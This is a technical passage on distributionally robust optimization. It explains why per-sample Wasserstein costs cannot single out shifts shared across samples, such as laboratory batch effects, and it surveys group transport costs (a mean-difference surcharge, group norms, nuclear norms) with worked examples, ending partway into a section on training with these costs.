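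Some radii exclude a shared shift but admit an opposed shift of the same size. If two samples with the same label lie at 0 and 1, moving the first up by 1 and the second down by 1 swaps them. The distribution is unchanged, so its distance from the training data is zero. Moving both up by 1 gives a distance of 1, so every radius below 1 excludes the shared shift but admits the opposed one.

The proof also works for plain distance and any other convex, increasing function of a norm. It carries over to ordinary adversarial training, where the cap ε limits each displacement separately. Concave costs are an exception. If the cost is the square root of distance, shifting the points 0 and 1 up by 1 has an average cost of 0.71 instead of 1, because the optimal plan leaves the second point in place and moves the first to 2. This reduction occurs only because one sample lands where another started,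 and it disappears when the samples are far apart.

A modeller who knows the direction of a shift in advance can assign a low cost to moves in that direction, but this does not favour shifts shared across samples over shifts that vary between them. Let k(δ) be the cost of moving any one sample by δ, and suppose the ball has to admit a shift of all samples by u and another of all samples by v. If k(u) and k(v) are both within the budget, so is the cost of any plan that moves some samples by u and the rest by v. Nobody knows beforehand whether the fifth laboratory will read high or low, so the ball has to admit both directions, and therefore also admits every mixture of the two.

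Alvarez-Melis, Jaakkola and Jegelka (2017), in *Structured Optimal Transport*, describe the same limitation for matching two given sets of points. They wanted points with the same class label to travel to the same region. Because the usual total cost multiplies the mass on each route by a fixed cost for that route and sums the results, they conclude that no cost of this form can make the cost of one more match depend on the matches already made. They replace it with submodular costs, under which each further match adds less to the total as related matches accumulate.

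### Two points and a threshold

The smallest example has one sample at +1 with label +1 and one at −1 with label −1. The classifier predicts +1 above 0 and −1 below it. Each sample moves by 1.1.

| Movement | New position of the +1 sample | New position of the −1 sample | Cost per sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | −0.1 | −2.1 | 1.21 | 50% |
| Both up | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 50% |
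| Towards each other | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 100% |
| Away from each other | 2.1 | −2.1 | 1.21 | 0% |

Each row's plan already has the lowest possible transport cost, because each label has a single starting point and a single destination. Penalising that cost does not distinguish the rows either. With a penalty coefficient λ, the adversary's objective is 1 − 1.21λ when the points move towards each other and 0.5 − 1.21λ when they shift together. Changing λ changes both objectives by the same amount, so moving the points towards each other stays ahead by 0.5 for every λ. An adversary with a per-sample cost chooses a shared shift only if no other movement of the same length does more harm.

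### Single samples, whole groups and the common budget

Researchers often express the limitation by saying that an ordinary transport cost treats samples independently. This can mean several different things.

The ambiguity sets described so far contain distributions of a single sample. Such a distribution states how often each value occurs, but not which values occur together. Suppose that each laboratory tosses one coin and adds either 1.1 or −1.1 to all its measurements. Compare this with laboratories that toss a new coin for every measurement. A measurement from a randomly chosen laboratory has the same distribution in both cases, so the two cases are one and the same member of the set. Yet they differ in practice. A laboratory that holds only samples of class +1 would see either all or none of them misclassified in the case of one coin, and about half of them in the other. The expected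 error is 50% either way. A set of this kind contains no joint distributions, so its cost has no dependence to reward. (A shift of exactly 1.1 in every laboratory does change the distribution of a single sample, which is why the rows of the table are different members of the set.)

One can instead treat a whole group of N samples as a single point in a larger space. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, study balls of this kind with the additive cost

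c^N(z, z′) = Σ_i c(z_i, z_i′)

If Q lies within ρ of P, then N independent draws from Q lie within Nρ of N independent draws from P, so the radius has to grow with the size of the group. The larger ball contains distributions in which the samples depend on each other, and a loss computed from the whole group can be sensitive to that dependence. In one example, two samples start at zero, the cost is squared distance and the total budget is 2ρ. For the loss ½(x_1 − x_2)², the worst case is 2ρ, which the adversary reaches by moving one sample to √ρ and the other to −√ρ. For the loss ½(x_1 + x_2)², the worst case is also 2ρ, with both samples at √ρ. The two losses lead to different joint movements, but both movements have the same transport cost.

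Even this distinction disappears for an ordinary classifier, because its loss is an average over samples. As long as the cost is additive, the ball over groups gives the same worst case as the ball over single samples, so training on groups changes nothing. Take any group distribution within Nρ of the reference and pick one of its N positions at random. The group's transport plan, restricted to that position, costs at most ρ on average, so the distribution of the chosen sample lies in the ordinary ball of radius ρ, and its expected loss equals the group's average loss. Conversely, drawing N independent samples from any distribution in the ordinary ball gives a group distribution in the larger ball.

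The last meaning concerns the adversary's search. Under a fixed penalty, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues, the searches for different samples are unconnected. A fixed radius connects them because all samples share one budget. Bai et al. (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, contrast distributional threat models with the usual pointwise attacks, which put the same bound on every input. In the dual problem, the samples are connected only through the scalar multiplier λ.

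The multiplier affects how far samples move but not in which direction. Suppose that two samples have one feature each, that the loss rises with slope 3 at the first and slope 1 at the second, and that ρ is 0.05 under squared distance. The multiplier is 5, and the samples move by 0.3 and 0.1. If the slope at the first sample drops to 1, the multiplier falls to about 2.24 and both samples move by 0.22. The second sample now moves more than twice as far, although its own slope has not changed. But if the first slope changes from 3 to −3, the first sample moves by −0.3 and the second still moves by 0.1, so sharing a budget does not push the samples in the same direction.

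### The price of a common random shift

An additive cost can even be higher for variation shared within a group than for unrelated variation. The clearest example is a long sequence of samples from one laboratory with a random batch effect.

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering the samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by drawing a distribution P at random and then drawing all the samples independently from P. For measurements from a randomly chosen laboratory, the draw of P determines the laboratory's batch effect, and the samples are independent once that effect is fixed. *Exchangeable optimal transportation and log-concavity* (Kolesnikov and Zaev, 2015) gives an example in which one normally distributed shift applies to every sample, which leaves the sequence exchangeable but makes its samples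 dependent.

Let ν be the distribution from which nature draws P, and let P̂ be the reference distribution of a single sample. Kharitenko and colleagues compare M samples from the exchangeable sequence with M independent samples from P̂, and prove that

the supremum over M of (1/M) W_{c^M} = E_{P∼ν}[W_c(P, P̂)]

The left side is the highest additive cost per sample over all group sizes. The right side is the ordinary distance from P̂ to the randomly drawn sample distribution, averaged over the draws. For laboratories, this is the mean distance from the reference to each laboratory's distribution.

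The upper bound in the proof is simple. For each possible P, moving M independent samples from P̂ to P costs M times W_c(P, P̂). Using the best plan for each P gives a plan for the whole mixture, so the cost per sample is at most the average on the right. The lower bound requires showing that no plan can improve on this average as M grows. Kharitenko and colleagues first combine the best plans for all finite groups into one plan for infinite sequences. They then split this plan according to P and look at the reference samples paired with each P. Averaged over all P, these reference sequences have the distribution of independent draws from P̂, which cannot be an average of different exchangeable distributions. The paired reference samples are therefore independent draws from P̂ whatever P is, so the plan's cost per sample is at least W_c(P, P̂) for each P.

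Kolesnikov and Zaev had earlier used a related formula for squared distance on the real line. In their formula, both sequences may have random sample distributions. They work with the cost per sample because the total cost between any two different exchangeable sequences is infinite.

The comparison with independent shifts follows from convexity. Let B be a random shift and P_B the reference distribution moved by B. If all samples share one draw of B, the cost per sample in a long sequence is the average distance E[W_c(P_B, P̂)]. If each sample receives its own draw, the samples are independent and each follows the mixture E[P_B], so the cost is the distance to that mixture. Averaging the best plans for the separate shifts gives one possible plan for the mixture, and therefore

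W_c(E[P_B], P̂) ≤ E[W_c(P_B, P̂)]

A common random shift never costs less than the same shift drawn independently for each sample, and it can cost much more. Let the reference be a normal distribution with variance 1, let B be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and use squared distance. Independent shifts merely widen the distribution to variance 2. The cheapest plan stretches every reading by a factor of √2, at a cost of (√2 − 1)², or 0.17 per sample. With a common shift, the group as a whole stretches along only one direction, the one in which all readings rise or fall together. The cost per sample is (√(1 + M) − 1)²/M for a group of M samples:

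| Samples in the group | Common shift | Independent shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.17 |

With a budget of 0.5 per sample, the ball contains the independent shifts for groups of every size, but the common shift only for groups of up to eight. The budget also limits only an average over laboratories, so a laboratory drawn once in a hundred times can have a shift as large as 10√ρ if all the others match the reference.

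### Where the limit does not apply

None of this is a defect of optimal transport as such. The theory allows any ground cost on a group, and the proofs above rely on adding up separate charges. For squared distance, the sum splits into two parts. Writing δ̄ for the mean displacement,

(1/n) Σ_i ‖δ_i‖² = ‖δ̄‖² + (1/n) Σ_i ‖δ_i − δ̄‖²

The first part measures the movement that the samples share, and the second measures how much their individual movements differ from it. A per-sample cost weights both parts equally. If the second part were weighted ten times as heavily, a shared shift in the two-point example would still have a cost of 1.21, but moving the points towards each other would have a cost of 12.1. An ambiguity set of radius 1.21 would then include the shared shift and exclude the other movement. Farnia and colleagues define group transport costs broadly enough to include this weighted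 cost.

The choice of reference also matters. Kharitenko and colleagues compare every sequence with independent samples from one distribution, whereas training data from several laboratories already contain shared shifts. Suppose the shifts of the reference laboratories have a standard deviation of 0.8, and readings within each laboratory have variance 1 as before. By Kolesnikov and Zaev's formula, the cost of moving to laboratories whose shifts have a standard deviation of 1 is only 0.04 per sample. The cost of moving to data in which every sample has its own shift of that size is 0.81. The additive cost is now lower for the shared shift because the reference already varies in that way. However, four laboratories give only a rough estimate of the 0.8. For a loss that averages over samples, the worst case is also still the same, since it depends only on the distribution of single samples.

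Sometimes the worst per-sample movement is a shared shift anyway. With a linear loss, every sample moves by the same vector, as the closed-form solution showed, so restricting the adversary to shared shifts would make no difference. Other losses can be compared with this case when the displacements are small. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of sample i, and let ḡ be the mean of these gradients. A budget of ρ under squared distance lets the per-sample adversary raise the average loss by about √ρ times the root mean square of the lengths ‖g_i‖. The best shared shift with the same budget raises it by about √ρ ‖ḡ‖. The ratio

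‖ḡ‖ / √((1/n) Σ_i ‖g_i‖²)

is thus the fraction of the adversary's gain that survives if all samples have to move together. It equals 1 for a linear loss. For the loss −y(w·x), the gradients of the two classes are exactly opposed, so the ratio is 0 if the classes are equally common and 0.5 if three quarters of the samples belong to one class. For 400 gradients of equal length in unrelated directions it is about 0.05. The ratio costs little to compute, because training software already provides these gradients, but it says nothing reliable about large displacements.

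### Safety and needless caution

One defence of the per-sample ball is that it contains the shared shifts, so any upper bound on a model's loss over the whole ball also holds for every shared shift in it. Kharitenko and colleagues use this reasoning to justify replacing a set they cannot handle with a larger one they can. The larger set also offers protection if the batch effect is not a pure shift, whereas training only against exact shared shifts gives no such guarantee.

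The usual reply is that guarding against impossible data makes the solution unnecessarily conservative. Kharitenko and colleagues write that an ambiguity set should for this reason exclude distributions that cannot realistically appear. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, warn that distributions inconsistent with the original data lead to poor average performance. They direct this criticism at the relaxed forms of the Wasserstein problem that make it solvable for neural networks, including the penalty method of Sinha and colleagues. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* gives a small numerical example from capacity planning, in which demand has three possible levels with probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. A radius of 0.15 is enough for the adversary to change these to 0.33, 0.04 and 0.63. A planner who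 guards against this distribution must treat the highest level as almost twice as likely as the data suggest.

The two-point example shows how needless caution can lead to a much worse classifier. Suppose the modeller expects shared shifts of up to 1.1 and so sets the radius to 1.21. The threshold at 0 then has a worst-case error of 100% over the ball. A classifier that always predicts +1 has an error of 50% on every distribution in the ball, since the labels are fixed and half of them are −1. No classifier can do better in the worst case, because the ball includes the distribution with both samples at 0, where no classifier can tell them apart. Robust training would therefore choose a classifier that ignores the data. Under shared shifts, however, the threshold at 0 makes no errors for shifts smaller than 1 and has an error of 50% for those between 1 and 1.1. It is never worse than the constant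 prediction, and it is far better for most of the expected shifts.

Reducing the radius does not solve the problem. Pushing a sample across the threshold costs 1 per unit of mass, so for radii up to 1 the worst-case error of the threshold classifier equals the radius. The classifier therefore beats the constant prediction only if the radius is below 0.5. But a ball of radius 0.5 covers shared shifts only up to 0.71, so there is no guarantee for larger shifts that the classifier would withstand. Even for shifts inside the ball, the guarantee allows an error of up to 50% where the actual error is zero.

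How much this matters depends on the size of the shift relative to the distance between the classes. If the two samples were at +5 and −5, moving one to the threshold would have a transport cost of 25, and the worst-case error at a radius of 1.21 would be less than 5%. Robust training would then keep the threshold, and the impossible distributions in the ball would do little harm. Measured differences on image benchmarks have also been small. Farnia and colleagues gained less than one percentage point under universal perturbations by training with a group cost. Gene expression data are closer to the unfavourable case, because differences between laboratories can be larger than the biological differences between similar samples. A ball large enough to cover the laboratory differences lets the adversary turn one kind of sample into the other.

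## Choosing a cost on a whole group of samples

A cost can be lower for shared shifts than for unrelated ones only if it depends on how the displacements of different samples relate to each other. A group cost C(δ_1, …, δ_m) does this by assigning a single value to the displacements of m samples jointly. The modeller has to choose C and decide which samples form a group.

### A surcharge on differences from the mean

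Squared distance already splits into a charge for the mean displacement δ̄ and a charge for the differences from it. The simplest group cost makes the differences more expensive:

C_κ(δ_1, …, δ_m) = (1/m) Σ_i ‖δ_i‖² + κ (1/m) Σ_i ‖δ_i − δ̄‖²

With κ = 0, this is the usual per-sample cost. With κ = 9, the differences count ten times as much as the mean. A shift b shared by the whole group has cost ‖b‖² for every κ, and as κ goes to infinity, the cost stays finite only for such shared shifts.

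To see how the adversary responds, approximate the loss near each sample by a straight line with gradient g_i, and let ḡ be the mean gradient of the group. The displacements that maximise (1/m) Σ_i g_i·δ_i − λC_κ are

δ_i = ḡ/(2λ) + (g_i − ḡ)/(2λ(1 + κ))

All samples follow the mean gradient equally, and κ only shrinks what each sample adds on its own account.

One way to choose κ is to use a simple statistical model of technical distortion. Suppose the distortion moves each reading by a laboratory effect with variance τ², which the whole group shares, plus an individual error with variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the log-probability of a set of displacements falls in proportion to its cost C_κ, with κ = mτ²/σ². For τ = 0.8, σ = 1 and groups of m = 40, κ is about 26.

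C_κ is a squared Mahalanobis distance on the vector that stacks all m displacements, so it gives different weights to different directions. Researchers have used such distances on single samples before. *Data-driven Optimal Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) learns the weights from pairs of samples, so that pairs that belong together are close and other pairs are far apart. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) measures a move from x to y by ‖Lᵀ(x − y)‖ and trains the matrix L by gradient steps. The resulting distance between discrete distributions is the solution of a linear program, and its gradient with respect to L is easy to compute. Both methods compute the cost for each sample separately, so neither can give a lower cost to shifts shared across samples.

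### From displacements to distributions

Farnia and colleagues turn a group cost into a measure of distance between distributions. Draw m samples X_1, …, X_m independently from P and move them to new points X′_1, …, X′_m. Each new point on its own must follow Q, but the new points may depend on one another. The group transport cost is

W_C(P, Q) = minimum over all such joint distributions of E[C(X′_1 − X_1, …, X′_m − X_m)]

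Labels stay fixed, as before.

If C is the average squared length of the displacements, W_C equals the ordinary transport cost. Each pair (X_i, X′_i) is a coupling of P and Q, so its expected squared distance is at least W_c(P, Q). Moving each of the m samples independently by the optimal ordinary plan achieves this bound. Making the new points depend on one another can lower the transport cost only if C is lower for related displacements.

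C_κ is never lower than the average squared length, and the two are equal for a shared shift. For κ > 0, the ball therefore contains every shared shift that is in the ordinary ball of the same radius, but excludes some of the other distributions. In the two-point example, with κ = 9 and groups of 40, the cost of pushing the points towards each other rises from 1.21 to 11.8. This is slightly below the earlier figure of 12.1 because randomly drawn groups rarely contain equal numbers of the two classes.

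The ambiguity set is still a set of distributions of single samples, so the joint distribution of the new points affects only the cost of reaching Q. If every reading moves up or down by 1.1 according to its own coin toss, the resulting Q costs no more than 1.21 even when κ is infinite. This is because, as before, one toss for the whole group produces the same Q, and W_C is the lowest cost of reaching it. A group cost therefore still allows random noise, but it raises the cost of movements that depend on the sample itself, such as raising type A and lowering type B, which caused the damage in the tumour example.

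### One search per group

With a group cost, the adversary's problem separates into one search for each group instead of one for each sample. The penalty form is now

max over Q of { E_Q[ℓ(X′)] − λ W_C(P, Q) }

As with a per-sample cost, the adversary can choose the joint distribution directly, but now all m new points must follow the same distribution Q. Without this restriction, the adversary would simply choose the best displacements for each group, with the result

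E[ max over δ_1, …, δ_m of { (1/m) Σ_i ℓ(X_i + δ_i) − λ C(δ_1, …, δ_m) } ]

where the expectation is over m independent draws from P. Removing a restriction cannot hurt the adversary, so this is an upper bound.

The bound is exact if C is permutation invariant, meaning that the order of the samples does not affect the cost. Suppose the adversary chooses the best displacements for each group and then shuffles the m pairs of old and new points at random. The old points are still independent draws from P, and the shuffle changes neither the cost nor the average loss. Each position is now equally likely to hold any of the pairs, so all the new points follow the same distribution, as the restriction requires.

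This argument fails if the cost treats the positions differently. Suppose the loss rises with slope 1 in a single feature, λ is 1, and the cost for two samples is δ_1² + 4δ_2². The unrestricted search moves the first sample by 0.25 and the second by 0.0625, for a value of 0.078. The two new points then have different means, so they cannot both follow the same Q. If they must, the adversary does best by moving each sample by 0.1, for a value of 0.05.

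The same symmetry simplifies the dual formula for the distance itself:

W_C(P, Q) = max over functions φ of { E_Q[φ(X′)] − E[φ_C(X_1, …, X_m)] }

where φ_C(x_1, …, x_m) = max over δ_1, …, δ_m of { (1/m) Σ_i φ(x_i + δ_i) − C(δ_1, …, δ_m) }

For m = 1 this is the classical duality of optimal transport. In general, a single φ does as well as a separate function for each of the m new points, because those functions can be averaged over all orderings to give one that does equally well. Ghoussoub and Moameni (2013), in *Symmetric Monge-Kantorovich problems and polar decompositions of vector fields*, prove a closely related result for N points that all follow one distribution. They assume only that the cost is unchanged by a cyclic shift, in which each point takes the place of the next and the last takes the place of the first. Some optimal plan then has this symmetry too, and one dual function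 is enough. Cyclic shifts would also work in the shuffling argument, since they too bring every pair to every position equally often.

The remaining difficulty is that the old points must be independent, a condition the classical theorem does not include. Zaev (2014), in *On the Monge-Kantorovich problem with additional linear constraints*, proves duality for transport problems with any further conditions that are linear in the plan. Independence is linear in the plan because it fixes the expected value of every function of the old points. The rule that labels change with probability zero is also linear. The theorem requires a continuous cost that stays below a sum of integrable functions of the separate points. C_κ meets this requirement if P and Q have finite variance. The limiting cost as κ → ∞ does not, because it is infinite for unequal displacements, but the shuffling argument for the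 adversary's problem still applies to it.

Going from a penalty to a radius works the same way as for a per-sample cost, because the worst-case loss is again concave in ρ.

For training, the empirical distribution P_n takes the place of P:

minimise over θ: average over groups of m samples of max over δ_1, …, δ_m of { (1/m) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i + δ_i, y_i) − λ C(δ_1, …, δ_m) }

There are n^m possible groups, so an algorithm draws them at random, most simply by treating each minibatch as one group. The searches within a group are now connected, so replacing one sample can change the direction in which all the others move.

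### Identical, group-sparse and low-rank displacements

Farnia and colleagues consider three kinds of structure. The first is the universal perturbation, which costs ‖δ‖² if all m displacements equal δ and is infinitely costly otherwise. This cost is the limit of C_κ as κ grows. For very large groups, the ball contains only the distributions of X + B, where B is a random shift independent of the sample X with mean squared length at most ρ. This fits an additive batch effect in data that start from a common baseline.

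Real batch effects are rarely so uniform. Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*, follow a common definition in which a batch changes both the level and the scale of each gene by amounts constant within the batch. In their formula, the scale factor multiplies a reading's deviation from the level expected for its gene and tissue type, so a factor of 1.1 raises readings above that level and lowers those below it. If the deviations have a standard deviation of 1, this stretching has a cost of about 0.1 under C_κ with κ = 9, far less than the 0.64 for a shift of 0.8. Its cost is infinite with a universal perturbation. A finite κ is therefore safer unless there is good reason to expect a pure shift.

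The second kind of structure is group sparsity, where the samples may move by different amounts but only in the same few features. Let Δ be the matrix with one row per sample and one column per feature. The group norm adds up the lengths of the columns:

Σ_j √(Σ_i δ_ij²)

Once some samples have moved a long way in one gene, moving the others in that gene adds little to the length of its column, whereas moving them in a gene where no sample has moved adds the full length of a new column to the total.

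DNA methylation, the pattern of chemical tags on DNA, offers a plausible case. Blood contains several types of cell, in proportions that vary between people. *Assessing the co-variability of DNA methylation across peripheral cells and tissues* identifies 30,514 sites, or 3.89% of those measured, where variation within one cell type dominates the variation in whole blood. At 20,888 of these sites, that cell type is the B cell. A change in B cells could therefore move the same limited set of sites in everyone, by amounts that differ from person to person. The shift would be only approximately sparse, because most sites reflect several cell types.

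The third kind is low rank. Any matrix of displacements is a sum of patterns, each consisting of one direction in feature space and an amount for every sample. The singular value decomposition finds these patterns and gives each a size, its singular value. The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, is low when a few patterns account for all the movement. Such patterns arise when a few hidden factors, such as temperature or the age of a reagent, affect many genes at once.

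*Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* describes surrogate variable analysis, a standard correction method that assumes the same structure. The method subtracts the known biological effects from the data and applies a singular value decomposition to the rest, so it can be used without knowing which samples were processed together. But it can also remove biological differences that nobody recorded. A low-rank adversary has a similar weakness, since a biological difference between tumours may also be a single pattern across many genes.

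The costs differ most clearly in extreme cases. In every row of the table, 40 samples with 1,000 genes each move a distance of 1, so the total squared length is 40. For comparison with the norms, the C_κ column shows 40 times the cost, which is a sum over samples. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Movement | C_κ with κ = 9 | Group norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raise the same gene | 40 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
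| Half raise that gene, half lower it | 400 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Each changes a different gene | 391 | 40 | 40 |
| All make the same shift, spread evenly over all genes | 40 | 200 | 6.3 |
| Each spreads its move evenly over all genes, at right angles to the others | 391 | 200 | 40 |

The group norm does not lower the cost of a shift spread over the whole genome, even when the samples share it exactly. The nuclear norm does, but neither norm distinguishes the first row from the second, because reversing the displacement of any one sample changes neither the column lengths nor the singular values. With a single gene, both norms reduce to the length of the one column, so raising type A and lowering type B has the same cost as raising both. The two norms therefore do not solve the tumour example or the two-point example. They favour samples that move along the same lines, even if they move in opposite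 directions. A modeller who expects a shift with a common sign in a few genes would have to combine the group norm with the surcharge κ.

### Two samples, two features

A small example shows what each cost does to the adversary's moves. Suppose that the loss is linear near two samples, with gradient (3, 1) at the first and (1, 3) at the second. Stack the gradients into a matrix G. The adversary chooses Δ to maximise

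Σ_ij G_ij δ_ij − Σ_ij δ_ij² − μS(Δ)

where S is the group norm or the nuclear norm, and its weight μ is 2. For the other costs, μ is zero. The universal perturbation adds the condition that the two rows of Δ are equal, and C_κ adds κ times the squared differences from the mean.

| Cost | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Per sample | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| C_κ with κ = 1 | (1.25, 0.75) | (0.75, 1.25) |
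| Identical displacements | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Squares plus group norm | (0.55, 0.18) | (0.18, 0.55) |
| Squares plus nuclear norm | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With the per-sample cost, each sample moves by half its gradient. With κ = 1, the difference between the samples halves, and their mean stays at (1, 1).

With the group norm, the adversary can solve for each feature separately. The gradients in the first feature are 3 and 1, which form a column of length √10, or 3.16. The best displacements are proportional to the gradients, so the adversary only has to choose the length t of the displacement column. It maximises 3.16t − t² − 2t, which gives t = (3.16 − 2)/2 = 0.58 and displacements of 0.55 and 0.18. The second feature is a mirror image of the first. Both columns shrink by the same factor, so here the group norm makes the moves shorter but no more alike.

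The group cost has more effect when the features differ. Let the gradients be (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first column is (3, 3), with length 4.24, and the second is (1, −1), with length 1.41. Since 1.41 is below the weight of 2, any movement in the second feature costs more than it gains, so the adversary moves both samples by (0.79, 0). The per-sample cost would have moved them by (1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5). Under the group cost, a sufficiently weak feature therefore stays unchanged in every sample.

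The nuclear norm applies the same rule to patterns instead of features. The original gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) are the sum of a shared pattern, (2, 2) for both samples, and an opposed pattern, (1, −1) for the first sample and (−1, 1) for the second. The shared pattern has singular value 4 and the opposed pattern has 2. Subtracting the norm's weight of 2 from each and halving the results leaves 1 and 0, so the opposed pattern vanishes and both samples move by (0.5, 0.5). These moves are half as long as under the universal perturbation because the nuclear norm also penalizes shared movement. Lowering the weight on the squares from 1 to 0.5 would restore (1, 1).

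The shared pattern survived only because it was the larger one. Samples of opposite classes might instead have gradients (3, 1) and (−3, −1), where the only pattern is an opposed one. With the nuclear norm, the samples then move by (0.83, 0.28) and (−0.83, −0.28), but the universal perturbation is zero because the mean gradient is zero.

### How large a group

For both norms, the weight must grow with the group size. Suppose 50 copies of the two samples form a group of 100. With the same gradient and displacement for each sample, every column becomes √50 times as long. A weight of 2 is then small compared with a column length of 22.4, so the displacements under the group norm return almost to their per-sample values, at (1.37, 0.46) and (0.46, 1.37). Keeping them at (0.55, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.55) would require a weight of 2√50, or about 14. Changing the minibatch size while keeping μ fixed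 therefore also changes the ambiguity set.

Large groups make shared patterns easier to detect. Suppose that each sample's gradient is a common vector ḡ plus independent noise with standard deviation s in each of d features. In a group of m samples, the common part has a singular value of √m‖ḡ‖, and the largest singular value of the noise is about s(√m + √d). With 1,000 features, the noise in one sample's gradient has a length of about 32s. For the common part to have the larger singular value, ‖ḡ‖ must be about a third of that length in a group of 10, a fifth in a group of 40, and a twelfth in a group of 400. A weight μ between the two singular values then removes the noise and keeps the common pattern. Larger groups require more computation, because the singular value decomposition has to cover the whole group.

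Group size also matters for the universal perturbation, for a different reason. The adversary may choose a new shift for every group, and a random group rarely has exactly the same proportion of each class as the full data. In the two-point example with the threshold at 0, the adversary can shift a group down by 1.1 if most of its samples have the label +1, and up if most have the label −1. Every group moves as a block, yet the error rate is higher than a single shift of all the data could cause:

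| Group size | Error rate under the worst shift for each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 400 | 52% |
| One shift for all data | 50% |

So for small groups, the cost still allows some of the movements it was meant to exclude. Drawing equal numbers from both classes for each group removes the problem in this example, and the shuffling argument still holds for such groups. Balancing the groups this way is an easy precaution for gene expression classifiers, which can have few classes and small minibatches.

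### Random minibatches and real groups

An obvious objection to treating a minibatch as a group is that there is no reason to expect its samples to shift together. They come from every laboratory, and nothing they have in common distinguishes them from the samples in the next minibatch.

The objection matters little if the expected change is the same for all the training data. If a fifth laboratory adds one vector to every profile, every subset shifts by that vector, including a random one. The random group only has to penalize movements that depend on the individual sample, which doesn't require a record of where the samples came from.

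The objection is serious when the training data still contain the laboratories' own distortions. A minibatch of 40 then needs four different displacements, one for each laboratory. A universal perturbation cannot produce them, and C_κ penalizes the differences between laboratories as if they were unrelated movements of single samples. The nuclear norm is more suitable because a matrix with only four distinct rows has rank at most four. If each laboratory forms its own group, each group moves by one shared shift, and κ adds nothing to the cost.

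Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Federated Learning*, use real groups of this kind. In federated learning, many devices train one model together while each keeps its own data. A phone's camera distorts all its pictures in much the same way, so the adversary chooses one affine map per device and applies it to every sample there. For device k, with m samples, it solves

max over Λ, δ of { (1/m) Σ_i ℓ(θ; Λx_i + δ, y_i) − λ‖Λ − I‖² − λ‖δ‖² }

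where ‖Λ − I‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. With a diagonal Λ, this covers a change of scale in each feature as well as a shift, much as in the definition that Laiho and colleagues use. The ten devices in the paper's image experiments were simulated, each with 5,000 pictures and its own small random distortion.

The penalty is on the map's parameters rather than the distance the samples travel, but a theorem connects the two. If no eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ] exceeds s, half the squared-distance transport cost of the map is at most max(s, 1) times (‖Λ − I‖² + ‖δ‖²). Apart from this factor, the penalty can therefore overstate the transport cost but never understate it. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that their objective is a lower bound on the corresponding distributionally robust one, so a low value does not certify robustness over a transport ball.

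A full matrix Λ would also be too flexible for gene expression. If a laboratory has 100 samples, each measuring 1,000 genes, and the profiles are linearly independent, a single matrix can send the profiles to any set of destinations. Only the penalty would then stop the samples from moving independently. A diagonal matrix and a shift together have only two parameters per gene, so they cannot move all the samples arbitrarily.

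Real groups pose their own difficulty because laboratories rarely receive the same mix of patients. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) find that differences in sample composition between data sets, together with technical differences, can bias cross-validated estimates of a classifier's performance. Differences in composition also weaken a group cost. Suppose that in the two-point example one laboratory has 75% of its samples from class +1 and the other has 75% from class −1. The adversary can reach an error rate of 75% by shifting the first laboratory down and the second up, even though all samples within each laboratory move together. If each laboratory had only one class, the rate would be 100%, as with the per-sample cost. In that case random minibatches are better than real groups, because they mix the classes.

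The groups themselves may be unclear. One data set that Laiho and colleagues use contains 107 colon tissue samples. Two preservation methods and two sequencing runs each left a batch effect, and the tissue types are unevenly spread over both. Grouping by either factor ignores the other, and using all four combinations leaves fewer samples in each group. If the two effects add up, a change in both produces a matrix of displacements with at most three patterns. The nuclear norm can favour such a matrix without anyone choosing a grouping.

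*Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* shows how hard the hospital case can be in practice. It studies a blood test for breast cancer that classifies patients by the RNA in their platelets. The researchers found a clear batch effect for the hospital of origin, which they could not correct without making the classifier worse. They then tried two classifiers on 37 new patients and 36 controls from a single centre, with the same protocol for collecting and sequencing the samples. The area under the curve, the probability that a patient scores higher than a control, was 0.55 for one and 0.54 for the other, where guessing gives 0.5. Training on batch-corrected data raised it only to about 0.63.

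The hospital is the natural group for such data, but these results do not show that a shared shift caused the failure. If the classifier had learned to recognise hospitals instead of cancer, no choice of C would supply the missing information about cancer. It is therefore worth counting the patients and controls from each hospital before choosing a cost. If the counts are uneven but every hospital supplied both, the modeller can weight the two classes equally within each hospital when computing the adversary's shift. In the two-laboratory example, this removes the adversary's advantage and lowers the worst class-balanced error rate from 75% to 50%. If some hospitals supplied only patients and others only controls, no weighting can separate the effect of the hospital from that of the disease.

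## Training with a group cost, and the results so far

Ordinary adversarial training finds its displacements by gradient ascent, which also works for a smooth group cost such as C_κ. It works less well for the group norm and the nuclear norm, which have kinks wherever a column or a singular value is zero. The best displacements often lie exactly at these kinks, and gradient ascent tends to step back and forth across them without settling. Farnia and colleagues therefore designed GDADMM, an algorithm that handles the kinks in a separate step with an exact solution. The name combines gradient descent ascent with the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard technique for splitting a hard optimisation problem into two easier ones.

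### One training step

For a group of m samples, the adversary maximises

Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i + δ_i, y_i) − λ { ((1 − α)/2) Σ_i ‖δ_i‖² + α S(Δ) }

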